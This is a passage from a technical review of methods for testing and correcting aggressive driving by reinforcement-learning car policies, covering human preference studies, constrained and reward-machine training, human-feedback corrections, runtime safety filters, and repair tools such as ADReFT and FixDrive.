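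In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues replaced the person with a program that had a known reward function and answered up to 100 questions. The best tests built from its answers were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. Answers beyond the first 50 added little. However, the tests judged sets of reward weights, not trained policies. A set counted as aligned if it agreed with the program on a much longer list of questions, drawn from at least 1,000.

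Accuracy fell to 72% at best in a pilot study with real human preferences, which members of the research team supplied. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned candidates, so guessing would score about 50%. To decide which candidates were aligned, they watched the best drive under each reward function and judged whether it looked reasonable. Brown and colleagues call this procedure unjustified, because a reasonable drive seldom includes the unusual situations that would reveal a bad reward function.

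### How passengers and other drivers judge automated driving

All of these methods depend on someone's judgement of good driving. If people like cars that drive as they do, aggressive drivers may approve of an aggressive policy. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 people, mostly students, in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*. Participants first drove in a simulator. On another day, they returned to ride as passengers and, without being told which was which, experienced four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own.

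On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. In each task, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46–67% failed to identify their own style correctly. One participant complained that the car left too much room, when it was replaying that participant's own driving. People seem to prefer the way they think they drive, so developers who want to retrain a policy on human feedback should ask people how they liked being driven, instead of only recording how they drive.

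A more recent motorway study found a difference in the same direction. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive a motion simulator and then adjust an automated car until they were comfortable with it. The automated driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, with longer headways and better lane-keeping. Some of this difference may come from the software, since an automatic controller is likely to steer and accelerate more steadily than a person at any setting. The headway result is better evidence of preference, although the system limited how dynamic even its sporty setting could be.

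*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) likewise found that only some people preferred their own style, while most chose a passive one that adapted to oncoming traffic. However, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, cite an earlier study in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred automated driving faster than their own. They also warn that researchers use "defensive" for different driving styles, which makes results hard to compare.

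Peng and colleagues interviewed 27 people aged over 60 after a ride through Delft, about a quarter of it on a motorway. The passengers believed that a computer was driving, but a hidden person was at the wheel. In the interviews, they favoured smooth, cautious driving that anticipates events. The hidden drivers were told to drive gently and keep large gaps, so the study has no aggressive ride for comparison. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022) describes an experiment that did include one, in which 24 people each took three automated rides on a simulated British road. They found a defensive human style more comfortable than an aggressive human style or a machine-learned one.

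In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), passengers continuously rated their comfort during rides in a calm and a dynamic driving style, some of which included a pedestrian. The pedestrian did not significantly change the lowest comfort rating in the calm style but caused the most severe discomfort in the dynamic one. This suggests that people who judge a policy only in light traffic may miss what makes it frightening, although the study did not use a motorway scene.

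Comfort is also an imperfect measure of safety. An exploratory analysis in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) suggests that people feel safer with lower jerk and slower overtaking, though the paper cautions that this may be specific to its scenario. If passengers judge safety by smoothness, they may approve of a policy that drives smoothly but follows too closely. Raters also agree on some aspects of driving more than others. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a study of ten people (2022) found that they had similar preferences for speed and collision avoidance but differed widely on keeping to the centre of the lane.

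Passengers can also enjoy a ride that forces someone else to brake, so a full assessment needs the other driver's view. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, put pairs of people in a virtual-reality motorway merge and told them they would meet only each other. In half the trials, the other car was automated and had a different colour. Participants pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt during each merge, and afterwards described any differences between the cars of each colour. Because they did not know that any car was automated, their opinions of automation could not influence how aggressive they found its merging.

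## Correcting the policy by retraining it

When tests or human observers show that a policy drives too aggressively, its designers can change what it learns from and retrain it. They can limit unsafe driving, rewrite the reward, add corrections from people, or penalise the policy for departing from one they already trust. Retraining adjusts the whole network, so it may remove good behaviour along with bad. A fair test of the retrained policy therefore measures speed and completed manoeuvres as well as crashes.

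### A limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the original reward and adds a separate cost, such as the number of seconds a car spends below the safe distance. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the expected cost within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward of a drive under policy π, and $J_C$ is its expected total cost. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. The first is better under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the second meets a cost limit of 8.

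The usual method merges reward and cost into one formula, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that changes during training:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

The program alternates between two updates. It improves the policy's score under L, then adjusts the multiplier λ by a step whose size depends on η. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is safe. Suppose the limit is 1 second per drive below the safe distance, η is 0.1 and the policy averages 3 seconds. Each update then adds 0.2 to λ, so the penalty for tailgating grows until the policy stops doing it. If the average drops to 0.5 seconds, λ falls by 0.05 per update and the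 policy can drive a little less cautiously.

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary training with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The advantage is that designers choose the cost and its limit instead of guessing the size of the penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. The objection is fair, but a limit such as "no more than one second per drive below the safe distance" is easier to discuss with a regulator than a penalty weight.

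A limit on an average still permits rare violations. A policy that tailgates for a minute on one drive in 60 and keeps its distance on the rest averages 1 second of tailgating per drive, so it meets a limit of 1 second. Limiting crashes directly is hardly practical because they are so rare. At the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for sober teenage drivers, there would be about one crash in every 62,500 drives of 1.2 km.

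One remedy is to give each situation s its own multiplier λ(s), so that safe driving elsewhere cannot make up for a dangerous moment. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes this as a way to address the weakness of limits averaged over whole drives. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies it to automated driving and trains an extra network to estimate the multiplier. The multiplier keeps growing in situations where no available action can bring the cost below the limit, so a high value marks a situation the car should avoid entering. SRMPC treats values above a threshold as infinite.

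Neither version makes the training itself safe, because the multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit. This would be a serious problem when training on a real road, but it matters little in a simulator.

Yan and colleagues used a Lagrangian policy as a baseline for their own highway method. In ordinary two-lane traffic it completed 96.9% of runs without a collision, against 8.6% for a policy trained on a weighted sum of speed and collision penalties. However, it did worse than the weighted-sum policy when merging from an on-ramp (57.1% against 97.3%) and when leaving by an exit (40.0% against 62.1%). Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so these results are weak evidence against Lagrangian training in general. They do show that its advantage over a weighted sum in one driving scenario may not carry over to others.

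### Safe distances, a reward machine and eleven networks

The method that Yan and colleagues propose, MoE-RM-SRL, blocks unsafe actions both during training and afterwards. It has three main parts.

The first is a safe-distance rule similar to the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which a program checks for each of the four neighbouring vehicles.

The second is a reward machine, a small set of states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move, so the reward can depend on earlier events as well as the present moment. Yan and colleagues use four states: keeping lane at a safe distance, keeping lane too close, changing lanes with enough room, and changing lanes without enough room. The two safe states give the speed reward described earlier, and the two unsafe states give none. If the car ahead is near and any neighbour is too close, the desired speed drops to that of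 the car ahead. The policy can then wait behind a slow car without losing reward, which removes one incentive to squeeze into a gap.

The third part is a mixture of experts, a group of networks from which a gate selects one or a few at a time. Yan and colleagues train 11 Q-learning networks and use one per decision. The first can speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lanes. Four others each lack one of these actions, and the remaining six each lack two. A fixed table lists the permitted actions for every combination of neighbouring cars that are too close. For example, if only the car ahead is too close, the permitted actions are slowing down and changing lanes, but if a car in the other lane is also too close, only slowing down is permitted. When the first network picks a forbidden action, the gate switches to the network that lacks it. If that network also picks a forbidden action,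 the gate switches to the network that lacks both. If the third pick is forbidden too, the gate takes the one action left.

One entry in the table is questionable because it lets a tailgater stop the policy from slowing down. If only the car behind is too close, the policy must speed up, hold its speed or change lanes.

Yan and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at six traffic densities, from 8 vehicles spaced 20–30 m apart to 44 vehicles spaced 5–10 m apart. They trained all the policies at the third density, with 24 vehicles. The surrounding vehicles used a random mix of three driving styles. Aggressive drivers had a target gap of one car length and drove 30% over the speed limit, while cautious drivers had a target gap of three car lengths. In a harder version, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way across when the policy's car was near. The table gives the share of runs without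 a collision.

| Method | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian | 96.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| Rule-based driver takes over in danger | 89.1% | 48.2% | 97.8% | 78.1% |
| Best-rated action that passes a safety check | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 38.0% |
| Same check with mapping rules | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 87.5% |
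| MoE-RM-SRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, a simple safety check prevented collisions as well as the full method did, and its combined score for speed and safe distances was only about 2% lower. The full method did better at exits, where it reached the off-ramp in 80.2% of runs, compared with 50.2% for the next best method.

Most of the improvement under forced lane changes came from the mapping rules, which count a car straddling the lane line as being in both lanes and let the policy abandon a lane change halfway. Adding them to the simple check raised the collision-free rate from 38.0% to 87.5%, and the rest of the method added 5.4 points. When Yan and colleagues removed parts from the full method, the rate fell to 37.7% without the mapping rules, 87.1% without the reward machine, and 38.8% without the 11 networks, though this last version may also have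 lost its safety check.

The method averaged 7.34 m/s on a three-lane road, with no collisions. With forced lane changes, its speed dropped by 9% to 6.69 m/s and 13.4% of runs ended in a collision. Yan and colleagues did not assign fault, so some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. They show the baselines' speeds only in a graph, and describe plain reinforcement learning as fast but increasingly unsafe as traffic gets denser. By their account, MoE-RM-SRL had few or no collisions at all six densities and kept a competitive speed. They do not separate the results by how aggressively the surrounding drivers behaved, so it is unclear how much harder aggressive drivers made the task.

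The policy's car could drive at most 10 m/s (36 km/h), well below motorway speed, and the other cars started at 5–6 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 30 m/s it would be nine times as long as at 10 m/s. The testing was also limited. The 1,000 three-lane runs lasted up to 40 seconds each and covered less than 300 km in total. A policy that crashed once every 100 km on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a crash.

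*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) builds the safety limits into the manoeuvres themselves. In the best version, the policy sets its speed continuously, within bounds that depend on the traffic, and chooses lateral manoeuvres from a short list. It can start a lane change only when the safety conditions for that manoeuvre hold. None of the policies crashed during training or evaluation in a simulated highway environment, and all performed better than a conservative driver based on the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL in both light and dense traffic. Lane changes consistently took about five seconds. A policy that controlled its lateral movement freely also avoided crashes, but its lane changes were often too abrupt, so safety limits alone did not produce considerate driving.

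### Rewarding a driving style over time

In the reward machine of Yan and colleagues, the state depends almost entirely on the current situation. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues make more use of a reward machine's memory by basing its changes of state on formulas in signal temporal logic. Software scores each formula by how far the recent driving is from breaking it, and a score above or below a set value triggers a change of state.

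Their highway-env reward encourages the policy to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane. Besides the condition for following too closely for ten steps, they define one for "lazy" driving, meaning ten steps without exceeding 25 m/s, and one for spending ten steps outside the right-hand lane. Each condition can carry its own penalty, and the machine can withhold the speed reward while another car is too close.

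Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained policies with several sets of rewards and penalties. Performance improved during training with every set, and changing the penalty for leaving the right-hand lane changed how often the policy passed a longer test of lane discipline. That test requires 15 consecutive steps in the right-hand lane at some point within 100 steps, so a policy can pass it while spending most of its time in other lanes. They present the highway results as curves, without a crash rate or average speed for each setting. The experiment shows that designers can adjust driving style through readable rules, but not how much each adjustment reduces speed.

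### Marking bad driving

In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) rely on a person to recognise bad driving when it appears, whereas writing a rule requires knowing in advance what to forbid. Their method, ITERS, trains a policy for 10,000 steps and shows the user the ten runs with the highest reward. The user marks stretches of unwanted driving, up to five steps long, and says what was wrong with them, for example by pointing to the car's sideways position.

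A few marks would not be enough to train a network, so the program makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch. It keeps the feature that the user named and randomises the rest. A network then learns to predict how many times the user has marked driving of this kind, and training resumes with a lower reward for it:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,\hat m(\text{last five steps})$$

Here $\hat m$ is the predicted number of marks, and λ is a fixed weight, not the multiplier from constrained training. The paper's formula has a plus sign before this term, but its text describes the term as a penalty. If the behaviour persists, the user marks it again and the penalty grows.

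In highway-env, the original reward had no penalty for changing lanes. A simulated user marked every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes. With the penalty weight λ set to 2, the retrained policy changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the intended reward from the start. With λ at 0.5 or 1, the penalty was too weak to match it within 50 rounds. Retraining with λ = 2 took 123 marked stretches on average, which is a manageable number for a person, although no real person took part.

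Gajcin and colleagues report neither speeds nor crash rates for the highway task, so the effect on safety is unknown. The comparison by Makantasis and colleagues showed that fewer lane changes do not necessarily mean safer driving. When the user names only sideways position, the program creates variants by randomising the surrounding cars, so the network learns to penalise repeated lane changes in any traffic, even those that avoid a danger. To correct rude cut-ins, the user would also have to name the gap to the car behind. The user sees only the highest-scoring runs, which may not contain a rare but dangerous manoeuvre.

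### Learning from a supervisor who takes over

A person can also supervise the policy as it drives and take the controls when it makes a mistake. A method called HG-DAgger adds the supervisor's actions to the training data and retrains the policy to imitate them. This works less well if the supervisor reacts late, because a takeover just before a crash shows the policy how to brake in an emergency but not how to avoid tailgating.

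Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use the timing of each takeover as additional evidence. The supervisor rates how late it came on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake (1) to a crash that has already happened or that nobody can now prevent (4). A network then learns a cost c(s, a) for every action in every situation. It compares a stretch of driving i that led to a takeover with a stretch j that did not, and assigns this probability to i being the worse of the two:

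$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}, \qquad C_i = \sum_{t \in i} c(s_t, a_t)$$

Training raises this probability for pairs in which the supervisor was at least as tolerant during i as during j. If even a tolerant supervisor stepped in, the driving was probably worse than anything a stricter one let pass. Across many pairs, actions that often precede takeovers get a high cost, while harmless actions that happened to occur in the same stretch do not. A second training term adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and trains the cost to match the size of each error. The final policy imitates the supervisor where recordings exist and avoids costly actions elsewhere.

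Zhu and colleagues tested this method, LfDI, with human supervisors in a version of highway-env with a higher speed limit and more vehicles. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Distances and speeds are in simulator units.

| Method | Runs that ended early | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 928 | 2.23 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 | 2.34 |
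| Cost from people comparing pairs of stretches | 83% | 513 | 2.30 |
| Cost from errors added to the supervisor's actions | 84% | 381 | 2.18 |
| EIL, which treats driving well before a takeover as good | 100% | 130 | 2.77 |

LfDI drove about 5% slower than HG-DAgger, and 60% fewer of its runs ended early. It also drove about 4.6 times as far per failure, which is a fairer measure because failed runs are shorter. Lower speed alone does not explain the difference, since the slowest policy in the table still failed in 84% of runs. The fastest policy failed in every run. EIL assumes prompt takeovers, so it counts some mistakes as good driving when the supervisor reacts late.

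The supervisor's ratings and the second training term both reduced the share of runs that ended early. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with a rough guess at the delay, that share rose from 34% to 58%. Without the second term, it reached 99%, and the speed rose to 3.01. Averaging several cost networks lowered the share to 28% at almost the same speed as the single network.

LfDI still failed in 28–34% of runs, far too often for a road, even after more than 2,200 takeovers. Some runs ended early because of steering mistakes, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from less aggressive driving. On a roundabout, LfDI again failed less often than HG-DAgger (24% against 36%) and completed more runs, but at a junction the improvement was small. The best evidence that delay itself does harm comes from a simulated walking figure, where HG-DAgger's failure measure was about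 three times as high with late takeovers as with prompt ones, using the same amount of data.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Supervision on this scale is expensive. Designers who already have an acceptable policy can instead train a new one on the imperfect reward and penalise it for departing from the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this can work because designers choose a proxy reward that agrees with their real aims in ordinary driving, and the agreement breaks down when training finds situations that ordinary driving never produces. For example, a high average speed usually means short journeys, but not when a car blocks the on-ramp.

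Many methods for training language models compare policies by their action probabilities, as the detectors of Pan and colleagues do, but on a motorway small differences in action can add up. Suppose a trusted policy follows 30 m behind a car at 30 m/s, a headway of 1 second. A new policy that accelerates by 0.1 m/s² more gains 20 m in 20 seconds, which leaves a headway of about 0.3 seconds. The new policy ends up in a situation that the trusted policy never enters, even though their actions hardly differ at any moment.

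Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation s and action a. They call this distribution the occupancy measure μ, and train the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, "base" refers to the trusted policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over the pairs of situation and action that the new policy produces. A pair that occurs 100 times as often under the new policy as under the trusted one contributes 99 to the average. It would contribute only 4.6 under the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio. Nobody can count visits to every possible situation, so a separate network learns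 to distinguish the two policies' driving, and the program estimates the ratio from the network's output.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward R. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta J(R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

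With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. Penalties on action probabilities provably cannot give such a guarantee.

They tested the penalty on the motorway merge from Pan and colleagues' experiments, in which a policy rewarded for average speed stops on the on-ramp. The trusted policy was a clone of the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the median true reward of five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

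| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy, unchanged | −2.28 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

The penalty on situations and actions kept the on-ramp from being blocked and achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave. Because the true reward mainly reflects commuting time, this correction shortened journeys instead of lengthening them. The result is weak evidence about crashes or short gaps, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not report. The penalty's advantage over penalties on action probabilities was modest here, but much larger in a task that involved controlling a patient's blood sugar. A χ² penalty on situations alone scored −2.18, hardly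 better than the trusted policy.

The result depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. At λ = 0.00001 the policy still blocked the ramp and scored −54.35. At 0.00004 it scored −1.15, and at 0.0002 it fell back to −1.85 because it stayed too close to the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best value using the true reward, which designers with only a proxy cannot do. Their theory suggests a value, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. Designers would therefore have to train policies at several strengths and test each one for aggressive driving.

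A trusted policy that tailgates is a poor reference for retraining, just as it is for detection. Penalising the new policy for departing from it puts little or no penalty on short gaps, so a proxy reward that favours speed will keep the new policy following too closely.

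## Correcting a finished policy without retraining all of it

Engineers can also leave a trained network unchanged and correct its decisions from outside, or add a small trained component that acts only in certain situations. This suits a policy that already drives cars on the road, because its tested behaviour stays the same wherever the correction is inactive. The policy remains as aggressive as before, so the correction works only if it detects danger in time and has a better action available.

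### Checking each action before the car takes it

A runtime safety filter checks the policy's chosen action just before the car carries it out and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) gives the usual form, which compares a safety margin Δ with a minimum:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } \Delta(s, a_{\text{policy}}) > \Delta_{\min} \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

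Most filters intervene in this all-or-nothing way, according to the paper, and researchers have paid little attention to the switching itself.

An early highway filter came from the car maker Ford. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning policy for a simulated three-lane motorway and checked its choices once per second. The check requires

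$$d - 3\,\text{s} \times \Delta v > 15\,\text{m}$$

where d is the gap and Δv the closing speed. If the check fails and the car is faster than the one ahead, the fallback depends on the time to collision: hard braking at 4 m/s² up to 2 seconds, ordinary braking at 2 m/s² between 2 and 3 seconds, and constant speed above that. During a lane change, the filter also checks the cars ahead and behind in the target lane, and it steers the car back if a gap becomes too small.

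A car travelling at 30 m/s, 15 m behind another travelling at 25 m/s, fails this check because 15 − 3 × 5 is 0. Its time to collision is 3 seconds, so the filter applies ordinary braking. But once the two speeds match, the filter allows tailgating at any gap, and only the policy's reward discourages it.

Nageshrao and colleagues used the filter during training too, and without it the policy never learned to drive acceptably. After training, they stored each action the filter rejected as a bad example and continued to train the policy at a lower learning rate. The number of interventions fell over 30,000 further runs but never reached zero. They suggest that the network's approximations or the rigid rules may be responsible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) argue that such fixed rules can miss collisions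 and restrict a car unnecessarily. They added a network that predicts the next few moments and penalised the policy during training when a predicted situation broke the gap rule. This reduced collisions but did not eliminate them.

A filter is usually fast enough to run while the car is driving. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which concerns adaptive cruise control, reports about 2 milliseconds per step for the policy and filter together on an ordinary processor. Finding a safe fallback is harder. The paper warns that its own fallback, emergency braking, does not necessarily keep the car safe. Hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, for example.

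### Judging the policy instead of the gap

A filter based only on distances treats a careful policy and a reckless one alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how well the current policy would cope. Before each decision, their program simulates up to 1,200 possible futures, each about nine seconds long, and intervenes when

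$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\pi}(s,a_\pi) > c$$

The left side compares the value of the best alternative action with that of the policy's own action. Both values count only time without a collision. Each collision-free step of 0.75 seconds earns 5 points, with later steps discounted, so the maximum value is about 46. With c = 1, the filter does not intervene when the policy's action is only slightly worse than the best alternative. It also stays inactive while the gap exceeds the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

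Cao and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated three-lane motorway with deliberately aggressive traffic, in which drivers aimed for headways of 0.3–0.5 seconds. They compared it with a standard filter that braked hard whenever the gap fell below the RSS distance, and with another that could also change lanes, but only if the manoeuvre was safe under worst-case assumptions. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, or about 7,200–7,400 km in total.

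| Driver | Filter | Collisions | Hard braking events | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following formula | RSS, braking only | 61 | 666 | 56.2 km/h |
| Following formula | Policy-adaptive, braking only | 54 | 420 | 59.3 km/h |
| Following formula | Worst-case, with lane changes | 66 | 687 | 56.2 km/h |
| Following formula | Policy-adaptive, with lane changes | 43 | 28 | 59.3 km/h |
| Human-like formulas | Worst-case, with lane changes | 106 | 1,227 | 57.5 km/h |
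| Human-like formulas | Policy-adaptive, with lane changes | 78 | 416 | 60.6 km/h |

The policy-adaptive filter allowed about 5% more speed in every comparison, with fewer hard braking events. The drop from 61 to 54 collisions could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are less likely to be. Some filters could change lanes instead of braking. With the first driver, the adaptive filter did this about 340 times and the worst-case filter 6 times. Cao and colleagues did not test either driver without a filter, so the experiment does not show how much the filters slowed them down. Both drivers were hand-written formulas, not learned policies.

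### Switching between two driving styles

Walters and colleagues replace the whole driving style instead of a single action. In their highway-env experiment, cars start in the Hotshot style, and a gatekeeper program switches a car to the Defensive style when simulated futures look risky. Both styles are settings of the same hand-written formulas, so the experiment tests a switching rule, not the repair of a learned policy.

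Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulates 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calculates a quantity called cumulative risk exposure:

$$\mathcal{G} = \sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{t+k}\bigr], \qquad L = -\bigl(R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{collision}} + R_{\text{defensive}}\bigr)$$

L is the loss at each step, averaged over the simulated futures, and γ discounts later steps. The speed term is highest at a target speed, and the collision term is a large fixed penalty. The defensive term starts at a maximum and loses an amount for each neighbouring car, in proportion to

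$$\frac{w^2 + \zeta}{2^m\, d}$$

Here w is the closing speed, d is the distance and m is the number of lanes between the cars. The constant ζ penalises closeness even when the speeds match, so steady tailgating counts as risky. The general theory adds a term for uncertainty, which Walters and colleagues drop because their gatekeepers can observe everything in the simulation.

The gatekeeper then averages each car's risk with that of its neighbours. It switches to Defensive when the average rises above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it falls below 1.8. The gap between these thresholds prevents constant switching, and each change of style takes effect gradually over ten steps.

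Each simulation had 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic with a strong tendency to change lanes, and gatekeepers controlled none, 4 or all 12 of the others. Controlling 4 cars led to slightly but measurably fewer crashes than leaving all 12 as uncontrolled Hotshots. With all 12 controlled, the crash record was close to that of 12 permanently Defensive cars for the first half of the run, then became worse. During that first half, the controlled cars also scored about as well on speed as Hotshots. Typically 10–40% of the cars were in Defensive mode at any time. Walters and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not give numerical crash rates or speeds.

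The results suggest that a car may avoid many crashes by driving defensively only part of the time. However, the gatekeepers had advantages that a real car lacks, including full knowledge of the surrounding traffic and shared risk estimates. The loss also includes a speed term, so the risk measure mixes danger with delay, and a car stuck well below its target speed counts as more at risk than one moving freely. Finally, a learned aggressive policy does not come with a defensive counterpart, so its designers would have to build or train one.

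### Learning when to intervene and how hard

*ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks to correct a driving system's actions. The State Monitor estimates how dangerous the current scene is, given the system's planned action. The Decision Adapter picks one of ten throttle or brake settings. ADReFT applies this setting only if the danger score exceeds a threshold and the setting is more cautious than the planned action. It can therefore slow a car down but never speed it up, and it does not steer.

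Cheng and colleagues first use recorded test drives to train the networks to brake fully at dangerous moments. A program labels a moment as dangerous if it is within 3 seconds before a collision or if any obstacle is less than 1 m away. This training makes the correction too harsh, so they then train the Decision Adapter by reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when the adapter's action stays close to the original, especially when the danger score is low, and 10 points lower if the drive ends in a collision.

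Cheng and colleagues tested ADReFT in the CARLA simulator on Roach, a driving system built as a single neural network, and Pylot, which has separate modules for prediction, planning and control. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that intervenes when the time to collision is too short. The repair rate is the share of formerly unsafe scenarios that become safe, and the retention rate is the share of formerly safe scenarios that stay safe. Each highway row in the table is based on 40 formerly unsafe and 40 formerly safe drives.

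| System and scenario | ADReFT: repair | ADReFT: retention | Simple rule: repair | Simple rule: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach, highway exit | 85.0% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 90.0% |
| Roach, on-ramp merge | 97.5% | 100% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Roach, all five scenarios | 90.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| Pylot, highway exit | 80.0% | 95.0% | 15.0% | 92.5% |
| Pylot, on-ramp merge | 95.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
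| Pylot, all five scenarios | 78.5% | 97.5% | 42.0% | 98.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the corrections smaller and more effective. With Roach, the average change to throttle and brake fell from 0.98 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the retention rate rose from 88.0% to 94.5%. The simple rule's average change was 1.11. The State Monitor flagged about 80% of the moments labelled dangerous, but nearly half of its alarms were at moments without that label. The labels are crude, so some of these alarms may have been justified.

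Testing a repair on equal numbers of safe and unsafe drives makes it look better than it would on the road, where most drives are safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drives would end in a collision. At its average rates for Roach, ADReFT would prevent 18 of those collisions and cause 54 new ones. It would reduce the total number of collisions only if more than about 5.7% of drives would otherwise end in one. The real effect is probably better, because some of the test drives came from a tool that searches for dangerous situations, and ordinary driving should trigger fewer interventions. Still, a deployed correction needs a retention rate very close to 100%.

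Cheng and colleagues gave both systems perfect information about the surrounding traffic. They acknowledge that real sensor errors could make the corrections less reliable, and that repairing some faults would require steering.

### Driving rules written by a language model

A correction can also be a rule that engineers can read before using it. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) generates such rules for Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system. After a drive that breaks a traffic rule, FixDrive calculates the robustness score at each moment to find when the violation occurred and when the score first fell below a near-miss threshold. It sends pictures of both moments and a description of the broken rule to the language model GPT-4 Turbo.

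The model outputs rules in µDrive, a small programming language for driving behaviour. Each rule specifies an event that activates it, any further conditions, the settings to change and, optionally, an event that ends it. In one case, Apollo turned across the path of a car going straight ahead. The new rule applied whenever a vehicle was less than 10 m in front, and set the following distance to 10 m, the yielding distance to 15 m and the overtaking distance to 20 m.

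Sun and colleagues generated 20 repairs for each of eight city scenarios, and between 15% and 100% of them worked, depending on the scenario. Each attempt cost about $0.08, and the whole analysis took less than 15 minutes, so an engineer can generate several candidates and keep one that passes a simulation. Later language models might produce more usable rules. Only one of the seven near-miss thresholds they tried led to a working repair in all eight scenarios. They chose that threshold on the same scenarios, so the success rates may be lower on new ones.

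The 22 repair programs were also applied to 269 other city scenarios to check for side effects. Completed drives rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. On the three maps, average speed rose by 10–14%, time spent stationary fell by 19–57%, and peak acceleration rose by 11–22%. The smallest distance to an obstacle increased slightly on average. Estimated energy use rose by 11% on one map and 33% on another, but fell by about 1% on the third.

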